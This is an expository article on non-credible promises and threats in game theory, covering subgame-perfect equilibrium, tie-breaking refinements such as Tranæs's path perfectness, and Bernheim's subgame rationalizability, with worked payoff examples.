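# Non-credible promises and the refinements of subgame-perfect equilibrium

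## Threats, promises and what subgame perfection rules out

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. A solution concept specifies which of the players' possible behaviours count as reasonable predictions. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1965 for games that unfold over time. It rules out predictions that depend on somebody carrying out a threat or keeping a promise when doing so would no longer be in that person's interest. It still allows some predictions that rely on doubtful promises. Since the 1970s, game theorists have proposed stricter concepts, called refinements, which differ in which promises they allow a rational player to believe.

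The problem exists only where nobody enforces promises. Bonanno (2015) distinguishes cooperative game theory, which assumes that players can sign binding agreements, from non-cooperative theory, which assumes that they cannot. Antitrust law, for example, can leave the firms in an industry able to talk to each other but unable to make an enforceable agreement on prices. A promise in a non-cooperative game is not binding by itself, so the listener has to work out whether keeping it will be in the speaker's interest when the time comes.

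### Threats and promises

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling describes a threat as a declaration that one will do something in a given contingency that one would plainly prefer not to do if it arose. A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and people need one "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". His example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear not to inform on him, but once free he would have good reason to talk, and he cannot rule that out beforehand. The bargain may therefore fail even though both want it. One remedy Schelling considers is for the prisoner to do something open to blackmail while the kidnapper watches, so that the prisoner has a reason to stay silent.

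Schelling also observes that a promise burdens its maker if it works, while a threat does so if it fails. Someone who threatens more than necessary usually loses nothing if the threat works, since the threatened act never happens, but someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess. In a game, a successful threat therefore concerns a situation that never arises, while a successful promise usually has to be kept during play, after the other side has done its part.

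Schelling did not think the border between threats and promises was sharp. Most plans for responding to another person's choice contain some of each, and he eventually treated the two words as names for aspects of one tactic, conditional self-commitment. In the simplest usage, a promise is a plan to respond in a way that benefits the other player, and a threat is a plan to respond in a way that harms them. Both are meant to influence what that player does.

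Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces how these questions reached Selten. At the end of a 1964 paper on cooperative games, Selten remarked that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to promises or threats, and that the cooperative approach had assumed these problems away. He made a similar remark in the 1965 article that introduced subgame perfection, which is about competition among a few firms whose customers are slow to switch.

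### Trees, strategies and subgames

Theorists draw a game of successive moves as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player, each branch is an action open to that player, and each end of the tree gives every player a payoff, a number for how much that player values the result. Payoffs follow the order of the players, so (3,1) means 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. When a player has to move without knowing what another player has just done, the points that the player cannot tell apart form an information set.

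Wolitzky (2024), in *Equilibrium Refinements*, defines a strategy as a complete contingent plan, with an action for every information set at which the player might have to choose. The plan must cover even the information sets that the player's own earlier moves make unreachable. Several of the disputes about promises depend on this last requirement.

A strategy profile, meaning one strategy for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. A point in the game tree is on the path of a profile if play reaches it with positive probability under that profile, and off the path otherwise.

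Slantchev (2008), in *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, uses Selten's example to show that a Nash equilibrium can include an irrational choice off the equilibrium path. Player 1 either ends the game at once, with payoffs (2,2), or hands the move to player 2, who chooses between (3,1) and (0,0). The game can be read as a market in which player 1 stays out or enters, and player 2, the incumbent, accommodates or fights. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 enters and player 2 accommodates. In another, player 1 stays out because player 2 plans to fight. Neither gains by switching alone, since entry would give player 1 zero instead of 2, and player 2 loses nothing by planning a fight that never happens. But if player 1 did enter, player 2 would accommodate, because that yields 1 and fighting yields 0. Even an uncertain threat can sustain the second equilibrium, since a one-in-three chance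 of a fight lowers player 1's expected payoff from entry to 2, the same as staying out.

Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* that if a strategy is best before play begins, it must also be best at every point that play reaches with positive probability. Otherwise, the player could raise the expected payoff by changing the plan at that point. Changing the plan at a point that play reaches with probability zero does not affect the expected payoff, so the Nash condition does not restrict what the player intends to do there.

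Selten's remedy was to require a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that could stand as a game by itself. A subgame begins at a single node, contains everything that follows, and does not split any information set. A strategy profile that meets this requirement, even in subgames that play never reaches, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE). In the market example, player 2's decision after entry is a subgame with one player, and its only equilibrium is to accommodate, so the profile with the threat is not subgame perfect.

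When all players can see everything that has happened so far, backward induction finds the SPE. One starts with the last decisions in the tree, picks the best action for whoever moves there, replaces the decision with the resulting payoffs, then moves up a step and repeats. Wolitzky states the standard theorem that every finite game of this sort has an SPE without randomization, and for generic payoffs (in practice, those without ties) it has only one. Where players sometimes move without seeing each other's choices, this simple form of backward induction is not available, but the definition of SPE still works. Van Damme notes that every finite game has at least one SPE, provided that players do not forget what they knew or did.

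Selten originally called the concept "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he judged that name premature because difficulties with unreached parts of a game remained. He renamed the concept "subgame perfect" so that he could use "perfect" for a stricter one.

### Trust, and promises that fall due on the path

Selten's example contains a threat, while the simplest game with a promise is a trust game. Player 1 can keep what there is, which gives payoffs of (1,1), or trust player 2 with it. Player 2 then either returns a share, which gives (2,2), or takes everything, which gives (0,3).

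| | Player 2 returns | Player 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 trusts** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Both players prefer (2,2) to (1,1), so player 2 has good reason to promise a return. Backward induction shows that the promise is not credible, because player 2 prefers 3 to 2 and would take, so player 1 keeps. But this result does not require subgame perfection. The pair (trust, return) is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 gains by switching to "take" while player 1 goes on trusting. Allowing mixed strategies does not change this. If player 1 trusts with any positive probability, player 2's only best reply is to take, and against a player who takes, player 1 does better to keep. Player 1 therefore keeps in every Nash equilibrium. Player 2 may still plan to return with a probability of at most one half, but never gets to move.

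The promise fails because Player 2 would have to keep it on the equilibrium path, where any action must already be in the interest of the player who takes it.

Schelling has a game in which a threat and a promise have to work together, and it shows the difference in one place. Player 1 moves first and either defies player 2 or complies. Player 2 then goes easy or strikes. (Schelling's labels are plain numerals.)

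| | Player 2 goes easy | Player 2 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 defies** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |

Without threats or promises, player 1 defies and player 2 goes easy, which gives payoffs of (5,2). Player 2 would like to threaten to strike if player 1 defies. Schelling points out that this threat is useless by itself, because player 2 would also strike after compliance, so player 1 would get 0 from complying and 1 from defying. Player 2 must also promise to go easy if player 1 complies. If player 1 believes both the threat and the promise, complying yields 4 and defying yields 1, so player 1 complies and the payoffs are (4,4).

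Now suppose that neither commitment binds. The arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium, because once player 1 complies, player 2 gets 5 by breaking the promise and striking, but only 4 by keeping it. The threat doesn't cause this problem, since player 2 never has to carry it out if player 1 complies. Imposing a penalty of more than 1 on player 2 for breaking the promise would make the arrangement a Nash equilibrium. It still would not be an SPE, because player 2 would rather go easy than carry out the threat if player 1 defied it.

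### An empty promise that holds up a Nash equilibrium

A promise that its maker would break can therefore support a Nash outcome only if the promised action lies off the equilibrium path. Textbooks seldom give an example. The online chapter *Subgame Perfection* introduces its topic by stating that off-path promises nobody would honour can sustain a Nash equilibrium, but its example is a threat, in which a café threatens a price war against a coffee van.

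Slantchev's *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (2014) gives an example that includes an empty promise. Two states are in a crisis. Player 1 escalates or holds back, and player 2 sees this move before choosing between the same two options. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, that side gets 1 and the other −1, and if neither does, each gets 0. In one of the Nash equilibria, player 1 escalates and player 2 plans to hold back whatever happens. This plan includes a promise not to escalate if player 1 holds back. The promise is empty because player 2 would then get 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back. But it doesn't affect the outcome, since player 1 escalates anyway. The SPE, in which player 2 would escalate if player 1 held back, leads to the same result.

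Promising a player a benefit for leaving the equilibrium path can only tempt that player to leave it. A promise that supports the path must go to another player, whose threat would not be worth carrying out without it. A third player can make such a promise. Suppose player 1 can stay out, for payoffs of (2,2,1), or come in. If player 1 comes in, player 2 can accommodate, for (3,1,1), or punish. After a punishment, player 3 either rewards player 2, for (0,2,0), or refuses, for (0,0,1).

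The profile (Out, punish, reward) is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets 2 by staying out and would get 0 by coming in, and players 2 and 3 never move, so neither can gain by changing plans. Player 2's plan is also sensible given player 3's, because punishing brings 2 with the reward and accommodating brings only 1. But player 3's promise is empty, because if player 3 ever had to decide, rewarding would yield 0 and refusing 1. Player 2's threat to punish depends on that promise, and player 1 stays out only because of the threat.

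Backward induction rules out this arrangement. Player 3 refuses, so player 2 would get nothing from punishing and accommodates instead. Player 1 can then count on a payoff of 3 and chooses In. The only SPE is (In, accommodate, refuse), with payoffs (3,1,1).

There is one more Nash equilibrium without randomization, (Out, punish, refuse). Here player 3 really would refuse, and player 2's threat is empty, as in Selten's example. An observer who saw only that player 1 stayed out could not tell which of the two equilibria the players were in.

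Player 3 has no motive for making the promise, since player 3 gets 1 whether player 1 stays out or player 2 accommodates. Raising player 3's payoff from Out to 2 supplies a motive without changing any of the equilibria, because player 3 never chooses between Out and anything else. The promise is no more credible than before, since benefiting from making a promise does not give a player a reason to keep it.

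### The outside-option game

Subgame perfection leaves one prediction in the games so far, but not when a subgame has several equilibria. The standard small example is a coordination game with an outside option. Player 1 first chooses Out, which ends the game with payoffs (2,2), or In. After In, player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 simultaneously chooses L or R.

| After In | L | R |
|---|---|---|
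| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both players want to coordinate, but player 1 prefers (T,L) and player 2 prefers (B,R). The simultaneous moves form one subgame, which begins after player 1 chooses In. To find every SPE, we first find the Nash equilibria of this subgame, then compare player 1's payoff in each with the payoff of 2 from Out.

(T,L) and (B,R) are both equilibria of the subgame, since neither player gains by switching alone from either one. In a third equilibrium, both players randomize. Suppose player 1 plays T with probability *p*. Player 2 then expects *p* from L and 3(1 − *p*) from R, and will randomize only if these are equal, so *p* = 3/4. Suppose player 2 plays L with probability *q*. Player 1 then expects 3*q* from T and 1 − *q* from B, which are equal when *q* = 1/4. The players therefore coordinate with probability 3/8, and each expects a payoff of 3/4.

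Going In is thus worth 3, 1 or 3/4 to player 1, depending on which continuation the players expect. The whole game has three SPE:

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| In, then T | L | 3, 1 |
| Out, and B if In | R | 2, 2 |
| Out, and if In, T with probability 3/4 | L with probability 1/4 | 2, 2 |

None of the three values equals 2, so player 1 never has a reason to randomize between In and Out, and the list is complete. Wolitzky discusses a game with the same structure but different payoffs and finds the same two pure-strategy SPE.

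In the equilibrium (Out B, R), player 1 stays out because player 2 is expected to play R. R is sensible for player 2 because player 1 plans to play B after going In. This plan amounts to a promise, since it gives player 2 a payoff of 3 for relying on it. Within the subgame, the plan meets the requirements of equilibrium because B is player 1's best reply to R.

The plan is strange, though, given player 1's first move. Going In and then playing B would earn player 1 at most 1, whatever player 2 does, while Out earns a certain 2, so no belief about player 2 could justify it. Player 1 would have to keep the promise to play B only after going In, and going In makes no sense for a player who intends to play B. Player 1 would even benefit from not being believed, because if player 2 expected T instead, player 2 would play L, and player 1 could go In and earn 3.

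### Doubtful promises that subgame perfection leaves standing

The plan to play B survives because subgame perfection requires only that play in a subgame be rational from that point on. Wolitzky describes the underlying assumption that players expect others to behave rationally in the future even after apparently irrational moves in the past. This makes sense if an unexpected move is a mistake. If the move was deliberate, player 2 could infer that someone who gave up 2 must be aiming for 3, and forward induction starts from this inference. A promise that is inconsistent with its maker's own earlier move is therefore one kind of doubtful promise that passes Selten's test.

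Another sort of promise is one that its maker is indifferent about keeping. If taking everything in the trust game yields (0,2) instead of (0,3), player 2 gets 2 either way. Both (trust, return) and (keep, take) are then SPEs, since player 2 gains nothing by switching between returning and taking. Player 1's choice between a safe 1 and a gamble on 2 or 0 depends on what the indifferent player 2 will do. Trusting is worthwhile if the probability of a return is above one half, but the definition of SPE allows any probability. The proof of backward induction in *Subgame Perfection* also lets a player break ties arbitrarily. Further rules are needed to determine which ties a player can reasonably expect others to break in their favor.

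Finally, two parties may make promises that each would keep as long as the other does, but that both would prefer to drop together. Suppose that two incumbents, players 2 and 3, have promised each other to fight if player 1 enters their market. If player 1 stays out, the payoffs are (2,3,3). If player 1 enters, the incumbents choose simultaneously whether to fight or accommodate. The payoffs are (0,1,1) if both fight, (3,2,2) if both accommodate, and (0,0,0) if they choose differently. Both fighting is a Nash equilibrium of the subgame, since an incumbent who accommodates alone gets 0 instead of 1. So there is an SPE in which player 1 stays out because both incumbents would fight. No player is indifferent in this equilibrium, and neither incumbent has made an earlier move that could contradict the plan. But once player 1 has entered, fighting can no longer deter entry, and the incumbents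 could each get 2 instead of 1 by releasing each other from the promise.

Schelling noticed this about threats in general. When a threat has failed to deter but has not yet been carried out, he wrote, there is a stage at which "both parties have an interest in undoing the commitment". He thought they might still fail to undo it, because different ways of doing so lead to different outcomes and the parties may quarrel over which to choose. The threat may then be carried out although neither side wants it. The two incumbents have less to quarrel about, because the alternative is better for both of them and for player 1, but neither can safely change course alone. Whether player 1 should fear them depends on whether they can talk to each other after entry and whether they would believe each other.

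## Promises a player is indifferent about keeping

In the version of the trust game where taking everything yields (0,2), subgame perfection lets player 2 either keep or break a promise to return a share, because both yield 2. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, defines a tie as relevant if a player gets the same payoff at two different ends of the game tree and moves at the last decision point that the paths to them share. Player 2's tie after being trusted is therefore relevant. If player 2 also got 2 when not trusted, that tie would not be relevant, because player 1 chooses whether to trust.

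At a relevant tie, backward induction has two best actions to choose from, and they may be worth different amounts to a player who moved earlier. The procedure has to continue separately from each, and each run ends in an SPE. In the ultimatum game, for example, player 1 proposes how to divide 100 units, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives two SPE. In one, player 1 claims all 100 and player 2 accepts every proposal. In the other, player 2 would refuse a claim of 100 but accept anything less, so player 1 claims 99. The tie supports a threat here rather than a promise, since player 2 gets nothing from a claim of 100 whether they accept or refuse.

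A player's indifference between options causes no problem when the other players are indifferent between them too. In a strictly competitive two-player game, whatever is better for one player is worse for the other, so if one is indifferent, the other is too. *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) shows that all subgame-perfect equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs if play always ends.

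### Tranæs's requirement

Tranæs's *Path Perfectness in Games of Perfect Information* (1992) proposed a refinement for games in which players see every earlier move. It requires threats and promises to be credible, as usual, but adds that "if credible threats or promises exist, they have to be used". The published version, *Tie-Breaking in Games of Perfect Information* (1998), selects among the subgame-perfect equilibria by breaking ties according to their strategic implications. A tie has such implications if it represents a credible threat or promise.

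Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) summarize the definitions in *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games*. A credible threat is a choice among continuations that give the mover the same payoff, where the chosen one lowers the opponent's payoff and thereby induces an earlier choice that favors the mover. A credible promise does the same by raising the opponent's payoff. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is path-perfect if, along its path and in every subgame, no player could profit by using such a threat or promise to influence an earlier choice.

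Whether a given tie supports a promise or a threat depends on what the indifferent player wants the other to do. This can be seen by changing only player 2's payoff when player 1 keeps:

| Payoffs if player 1 keeps | Player 2 would like player 1 to | Useful plan for player 2 | SPE that meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | trust | return (a promise) | (trust, return) |
| 1, 3 | keep | take (a threat) | (keep, take) |
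| 1, 2 | do either | none | both |

Both pairs are SPE in every row because player 2 is always indifferent between taking and returning. In the first row, (keep, take) fails because player 2 gets 1 but could get 2 by planning to return, and loses nothing by returning instead of taking. In the second row, the same reasoning rules out (trust, return).

Tranæs proves that every finite game of perfect information has at least one SPE that meets the requirement, and Bhagat and colleagues add that there is always one without randomization. Tranæs also applies the requirement to a simple market game, where it substantially narrows the set of equilibria. The ultimatum game illustrates how this can happen if player 1 is a seller naming a price and player 2 is a buyer. Player 2 loses nothing by refusing a claim of 100, and doing so makes player 1 settle for 99, so only the second equilibrium meets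 the requirement.

The restriction to finite games matters. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, describes a plaintiff who makes a final settlement demand to a defendant whose expected cost of going to trial is 60. If demands must be in whole cents, there are two perfect equilibria. In one, the plaintiff demands 60 and the defendant accepts. In the other, the plaintiff demands 59.99 because the defendant would refuse 60. Tranæs's requirement favors the second. But if the plaintiff can demand any amount, the defendant must accept 60 in equilibrium, even though refusing it would cost the defendant nothing. If the defendant refused 60, the plaintiff would have no best demand, because any demand below 60 could be raised slightly and still be accepted.

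### Megiddo's Indifference game

In *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, Megiddo (2023) studies a game in which player 2 is indifferent at every decision. Player 1 chooses between two nodes. At the first, player 2 picks outcome A, with payoffs (1,0), or B, with (0,0). At the second, player 2 picks C, with (1,1), or D, with (0,1). Each player's payoff therefore depends only on the other's choice.

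Megiddo calls a rational choice friendly to another player if it is the best for that player among the choices that are best for the chooser, and unfriendly otherwise. Player 2's friendly choices are A and C, and the unfriendly ones are B and D. Player 1 could get 1 or 0 at either node, so Megiddo treats player 1 as indifferent between the nodes too. Megiddo calls the CD node player 1's friendly choice because it gives player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

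Player 2 has four strategies. The first letter of each name is the reply to a friendly choice (CD), and the second is the reply to an unfriendly one (AB).

| Player 2's strategy | Payoffs if player 1 chooses CD | Payoffs if player 1 chooses AB | Player 1's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FU: C after CD, B after AB | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | CD |
| UF: D after CD, A after AB | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | AB |
| FF: C after CD, A after AB | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | either |
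| UU: D after CD, B after AB | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | either |

FU is tit-for-tat, rewarding a friendly move and punishing an unfriendly one. Player 1's only best response to it is CD, which leads to (1,1). As in Schelling's game, player 2 needs both the promise and the threat, because player 1 gets 1 at either node against FF and 0 at either node against UU, and so has no reason to prefer CD. Unlike in Schelling's game, player 2 gives up nothing by carrying out either one.

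Each of player 2's four strategies is optimal at both nodes, so pairing each with a best response of player 1 gives six pure-strategy SPE: (CD, FU), (AB, UF), (CD, FF), (AB, FF), (CD, UU) and (AB, UU). Together they produce all four outcomes.

Tranæs's requirement rules out the three equilibria in which player 1 chooses AB. Player 2 gets 0 in each of them and could get 1 by switching to FU, if player 1 responded to the switch. The status of (CD, FF) and (CD, UU) depends on how one reads the requirement. Player 2 already gets 1 in both and can't gain by influencing player 1, so the definition in Bhagat and colleagues would allow them. But player 1 is indifferent between AB and CD in these equilibria and only happens to choose CD. If player 2 has to use every available threat and promise, as Tranæs's 1992 wording suggests, only (CD, FU) remains. Similarly, Megiddo ranks FU above FF because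 FU guarantees player 2 a payoff of 1 against a rational player 1, while FF does so only if player 1 is friendly.

The case for (1,1) is weaker if player 2 can randomize. Suppose player 2 is friendly with probability *x* after CD and with probability *y* after AB. Player 1's expected payoffs at the two nodes are then also *x* and *y*, so player 1 chooses CD whenever *x* is greater than *y*. Self-interest therefore gives player 2 a reason to make *x* greater than *y*, but no reason to make *x* large. If player 2 promised to be friendly 2% of the time after CD and 1% of the time after AB, player 1 would still choose CD, with an expected payoff of 0.02.

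Tit-for-tat and Tranæs's requirement also differ when player 2 cannot affect player 1's earlier choice. If player 1 got a payoff of 3 from keeping instead of trusting in the trust game, no promise could induce trust, and Tranæs's requirement would allow either reply by player 2. Under tit-for-tat, player 2 would still return a share if player 1 trusted anyway.

Megiddo extends the idea to a game with an extra first move, in which player 2 picks one of two subgames of this type. If player 2 plays tit-for-tat afterwards, the subgames' payoffs are (2,1) and (1,1), so player 2 is indifferent between them and player 1 prefers the first. Player 1 might threaten to be unfriendly if player 2 picks the second, but Megiddo points out that this threat is not credible, because player 2's tit-for-tat would then lower player 1's payoff by one unit.

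### Why rationality alone eliminates nothing

Battigalli has an example with the same structure. Player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 then chooses between left and right. Player 2 is indifferent after either move, so each choice involves a relevant tie. Battigalli applies two procedures that do not assume equilibrium. Iterated weak dominance repeatedly deletes strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Extensive-form rationalizability (EFR) keeps strategies that are optimal given beliefs that, as far as possible, treat the opponent's moves as rational. In perfect-information games without relevant ties, both procedures lead to the same outcome as the unique SPE. In this example, neither deletes any strategies.

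This is easy to check in Megiddo's game. Player 1 does better with CD against FU and with AB against UF, so both choices survive. Player 2's four strategies give player 2 the same payoff as one another against each of player 1's choices, so they also survive, and all eight combinations remain. Requiring equilibrium removes only (AB, FU) and (CD, UF), in which player 1 has guessed wrong about player 2's plan.

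Battigalli's result holds for every value of a parameter *u*, which affects whether player 2 prefers L or R. Battigalli remarks that if *u* is less than 1, player 2 could credibly announce the reply *r* after L to induce R. The procedures and the equilibrium condition do not take this preference into account because player 2 cannot choose between L and R, but Tranæs's requirement does. *Credible equilibrium* (2022) introduces a different refinement for repeated situations, but it does not help here because it coincides with SPE under perfect information.

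### Do small payoff changes remove the problem?

One could object that exact ties are too rare to matter. The textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) calls a statement generically true if, for every game tree, it holds for all payoffs except a set whose closure has measure zero. Ties are exceptional in this sense because, if we plot player 2's payoffs from returning and taking as a point in the plane, the ties lie on a diagonal line, which has no area. At a tie, adding any small amount to the payoff from returning makes (trust, return) the only SPE, and subtracting it leaves only (keep, take).

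Megiddo replies that a tiny change for the indifferent player can have large effects on others, whose reactions may then have large effects on the indifferent player. This happens in the Indifference game. Adding 0.001 to player 2's payoffs at B and C makes FU player 2's only optimal strategy, so player 1 chooses CD and player 2 gets 1.001. Adding it at A and D instead makes UF the only optimal strategy, so player 1 chooses AB and player 2 gets 0.001. A preference worth 0.001 can therefore reduce player 2's payoff by almost 1. The objection is correct that each changed game has a clear prediction, but someone who knows only that player 2 is nearly indifferent can't tell which game applies.

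Some payoff ties also come from the rules of the game. *Sequential Games* notes that varying the payoffs at some ends of a game and not at others makes sense if every end is a different outcome. But different ends can lead to the same outcome for a player, such as losing an ascending auction or getting a particular place in a school admissions procedure. The textbook calls such games important even though they are not generic. A losing bidder who cares only about winning and their own payment is indifferent to the price the winner pays, even though that price matters to the winner.

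Rasmusen is right that the tie in the lawsuit is unimportant, since the plaintiff can give the defendant a strict reason to settle by asking for one cent less. In the ultimatum game, player 1 can break the tie by giving up one unit in a hundred. But in the trust game and the Indifference game, player 1 cannot offer player 2 better terms, so how player 2 breaks the tie can double player 1's payoff or reduce it to zero.

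### Does a rational player have to use the promise?

Tranæs's requirement is defended on the grounds that a player would be foolish not to adopt a plan they can gain from and would lose nothing by carrying out. But the gain depends on player 1 believing in the plan. In the equilibrium (keep, take), player 2 gains nothing by privately switching to "return", since player 1 goes on keeping. Player 2 gains only if player 1 learns of the switch and believes in it.

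An announcement may not be enough to make player 1 trust player 2. If player 1's keeping gives (1,1), player 2 gets 2 from being trusted whether or not a return follows, so a player 2 who intends to take has as much reason to promise a return as one who intends to make it. Player 1 therefore learns little from the promise. The same is true in the Indifference game, where player 2 gets 1 after CD whatever reply player 2 planned. Battigalli's announcement is credible in the sense that player 2, who is indifferent about keeping it, would have no reason to break it.

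Tranæs bases the refinement on forward induction, which treats past moves as deliberate. But in these two games, player 2 has made no move for player 1 to interpret. Player 2 can infer from being trusted that player 1 expects a return, but this doesn't break the tie.

Megiddo accepts that rationality requires only that a player choose a best action, and lets a secondary preference break ties. This preference may depend on how the other player has behaved. In the model of Bhagat and colleagues, players also bring their way of breaking ties to the game. Each player commits in advance to being friendly or antagonistic at every tie, whatever has happened before, and the choice of attitude is not part of the equilibrium.

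Their results show that self-interest does not always favor the same attitude. Two players take turns removing pebbles from a heap, and each wants to collect as many as possible. With 61 pebbles and permitted moves of 4, 5 or 9, two friendly players end up with 33 and 28. If the second player becomes antagonistic, taking 5 or 9 becomes less attractive to the first player, who is now indifferent among all three moves. The first player, still friendly, takes 4 because that is best for the second player, and they end up with 32 and 29. With 36 pebbles and moves of 3, 8, 11 or 13, the same switch lowers the second player's total from 14 to 13, while the first player still gets 22.

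The rule that credible promises must be used therefore assumes, in addition to rationality, that player 1 expects player 2 to break ties in whatever way would have been most useful to player 2 beforehand. Even the slightest preference for keeping promises would justify this expectation, because returning would then be player 2's only optimal choice. But if player 2 instead slightly enjoys getting the better of someone, the only optimal choice is to take, and a player 1 who thinks this more likely should keep the 1.

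## Rationalizability applied subgame by subgame

In an equilibrium, every player's plan is a best reply to the others' actual plans. Subgame perfection and Tranæs's requirement both build on this condition, so under either one, player 1 does not trust a player 2 who plans to take everything. But player 1 cannot see player 2's plan, and a rational player can still guess wrong.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, therefore asked which strategies a player could choose if the only common knowledge were the game and everyone's rationality. David Pearce independently published the same idea that year. Both called such strategies rationalizable. A rational player has a conjecture, which is a probability distribution over the others' strategies, and chooses a best response to it. The conjecture must be consistent with the others' rationality, but it may be wrong.

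### Rationalizable strategies in a one-shot game

To find the rationalizable strategies of a finite game, we delete every strategy that is not a best response to any conjecture. We then consider only conjectures that give the deleted strategies zero probability, delete every strategy that is no longer a best response to any of them, and repeat until no more strategies can be deleted. Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, use an example from Andrés Perea that contains the following simultaneous-move game.

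| | Player 2 plays f | Player 2 plays g | Player 2 plays h |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays c** | 2, 3 | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays d** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays e** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 6, 0 |

Player 2 gets nothing from h and at least 1 from f or g, so h is deleted. Player 1 has a reason to choose e only if h is likely. Without h, e yields 1 and c yields at least 2, so e is deleted too. The deletions stop there, because c is the best response to g, g to d, d to f, and f to c. Player 1 can justify c by believing that player 2 will choose g because player 2 expects d, and that player 2 expects d because player 2 thinks player 1 expects f, and so on around the cycle.

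If player 1 chooses c for this reason and player 2, expecting c, chooses f, player 1 gets 2 instead of the hoped-for 5. Both have behaved rationally, and only player 1 has guessed wrong. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses c and d with equal probability, and player 2 chooses f with probability 3/4 and g with probability 1/4.

Bernheim grants that people often have good reasons to expect an equilibrium, for example after they have agreed on one. But he regards these reasons as psychological, and borrows an example from Schelling to show how they can fail. Two people must meet in New York but have not arranged where. Natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, so two natives or two tourists will probably find each other. But a native and a tourist who each know the other's habit have no obvious place to go.

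Dropping the assumption that players' expectations are correct makes predictions much weaker in some games. In Bernheim's model of firms choosing how much to produce, only the Nash outputs are rationalizable when there are two firms, but every output from zero to the monopoly output is rationalizable when there are three or more.

### How plain rationalizability lets in an empty promise

In the original trust game, player 2 gains more by taking everything than by returning a share. But returning is a best response if player 2 is certain that player 1 will keep, since player 2 then never moves. Player 1's best response is to trust if player 2 will return and to keep if player 2 will take, and player 2's best response to trust is to take. All four strategies are therefore rationalizable, although player 1 does not trust in any Nash equilibrium.

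Hammond (1991) makes this point in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour* with a game of the same structure. Player 2 can justify planning to keep the promise only if she is sure that the occasion to keep it will never arise.

### Bernheim's subgame rationalizability

Bernheim's remedy was to apply Selten's idea to the players' conjectures. Player 1 has a conjecture about player 2's strategy, another about what player 2 expects player 1 to do, and so on without end. Bernheim works with point conjectures, each of which specifies a single strategy, and notes that the approach extends directly to probabilistic ones. The conjectures are subgame consistent if each strategy in them is a best response, in every proper subgame, to what the player using it is conjectured to expect. A strategy is subgame rationalizable if it is a best response to subgame-consistent conjectures in the whole game and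 in every proper subgame.

His Proposition 6.1 concerns games of perfect information in which no player is indifferent between any two ends of the tree. In such a game, each player has exactly one subgame-rationalizable strategy, and together these strategies form the SPE. The proof works backwards from the last decisions. The earlier three-player game, in which player 3 promises to reward player 2 for punishing player 1's entry, shows the steps:

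1. Refusing is best for player 3 whatever player 3 believes. Every conjecture about player 3 must therefore include a refusal. This covers what player 2 expects, what player 1 expects, and what player 1 thinks player 2 expects.
2. We can now replace player 3's decision with the payoffs from refusing. Accommodating is then best for player 2, so every conjecture about player 2 must have player 2 accommodate.
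3. Player 1 must therefore expect player 2 to accommodate, and comes in.

Some payoffs in this game repeat, so it does not exactly meet the proposition's condition. The argument still works because no player ever has to choose between two equal payoffs.

Bernheim called the result "rather remarkable", since it derives an equilibrium without assuming that anyone's expectations are correct. The expectations turn out correct because at each step a player can expect only one thing. But when a subgame has several equilibria, we can no longer replace it with a single pair of payoffs, and players who move earlier may disagree about what would happen there.

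### The outside-option game

In the outside-option game, Out guarantees player 1 a payoff of 2, while In leads to a subgame with two pure-strategy equilibria: (T,L), with payoffs (3,1), and (B,R), with payoffs (1,3). All four actions are rationalizable in the subgame because T and L are best responses to each other, as are B and R.

With point conjectures, a player 1 who expects L would play T in the subgame and get 3, so this player goes In. A player 1 who expects R would play B and get only 1, so this player stays Out. Player 2's best response is L to the first of these plans and R to the second. This leaves two strategies for each player, and any combination of them can occur:

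| | Player 2 plans L | Player 2 plans R |
|---|---|---|
| **In, then T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Out, and B if In** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The top left and bottom right cells are the game's two pure-strategy SPE. In the other two cells, at least one player's expectation is wrong. At the top right, player 1 goes In expecting L, player 2 plays R expecting B, and both get nothing. At the bottom left, player 1 stays Out expecting R, though player 2 would have played L.

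Probabilistic conjectures add one more strategy. If player 1 thinks player 2 will play L with probability *q*, the expected payoff in the subgame is 3*q* from T and 1 − *q* from B. T is better than B when *q* is above 1/4, but better than the sure 2 only when *q* is above 2/3. Between these values, player 1 takes the sure 2 but would play T if the subgame were reached.

| Player 1's probability of L | Player 1's strategy |
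|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | In, then T |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Out, and T if In |
| Below 1/4 | Out, and B if In |

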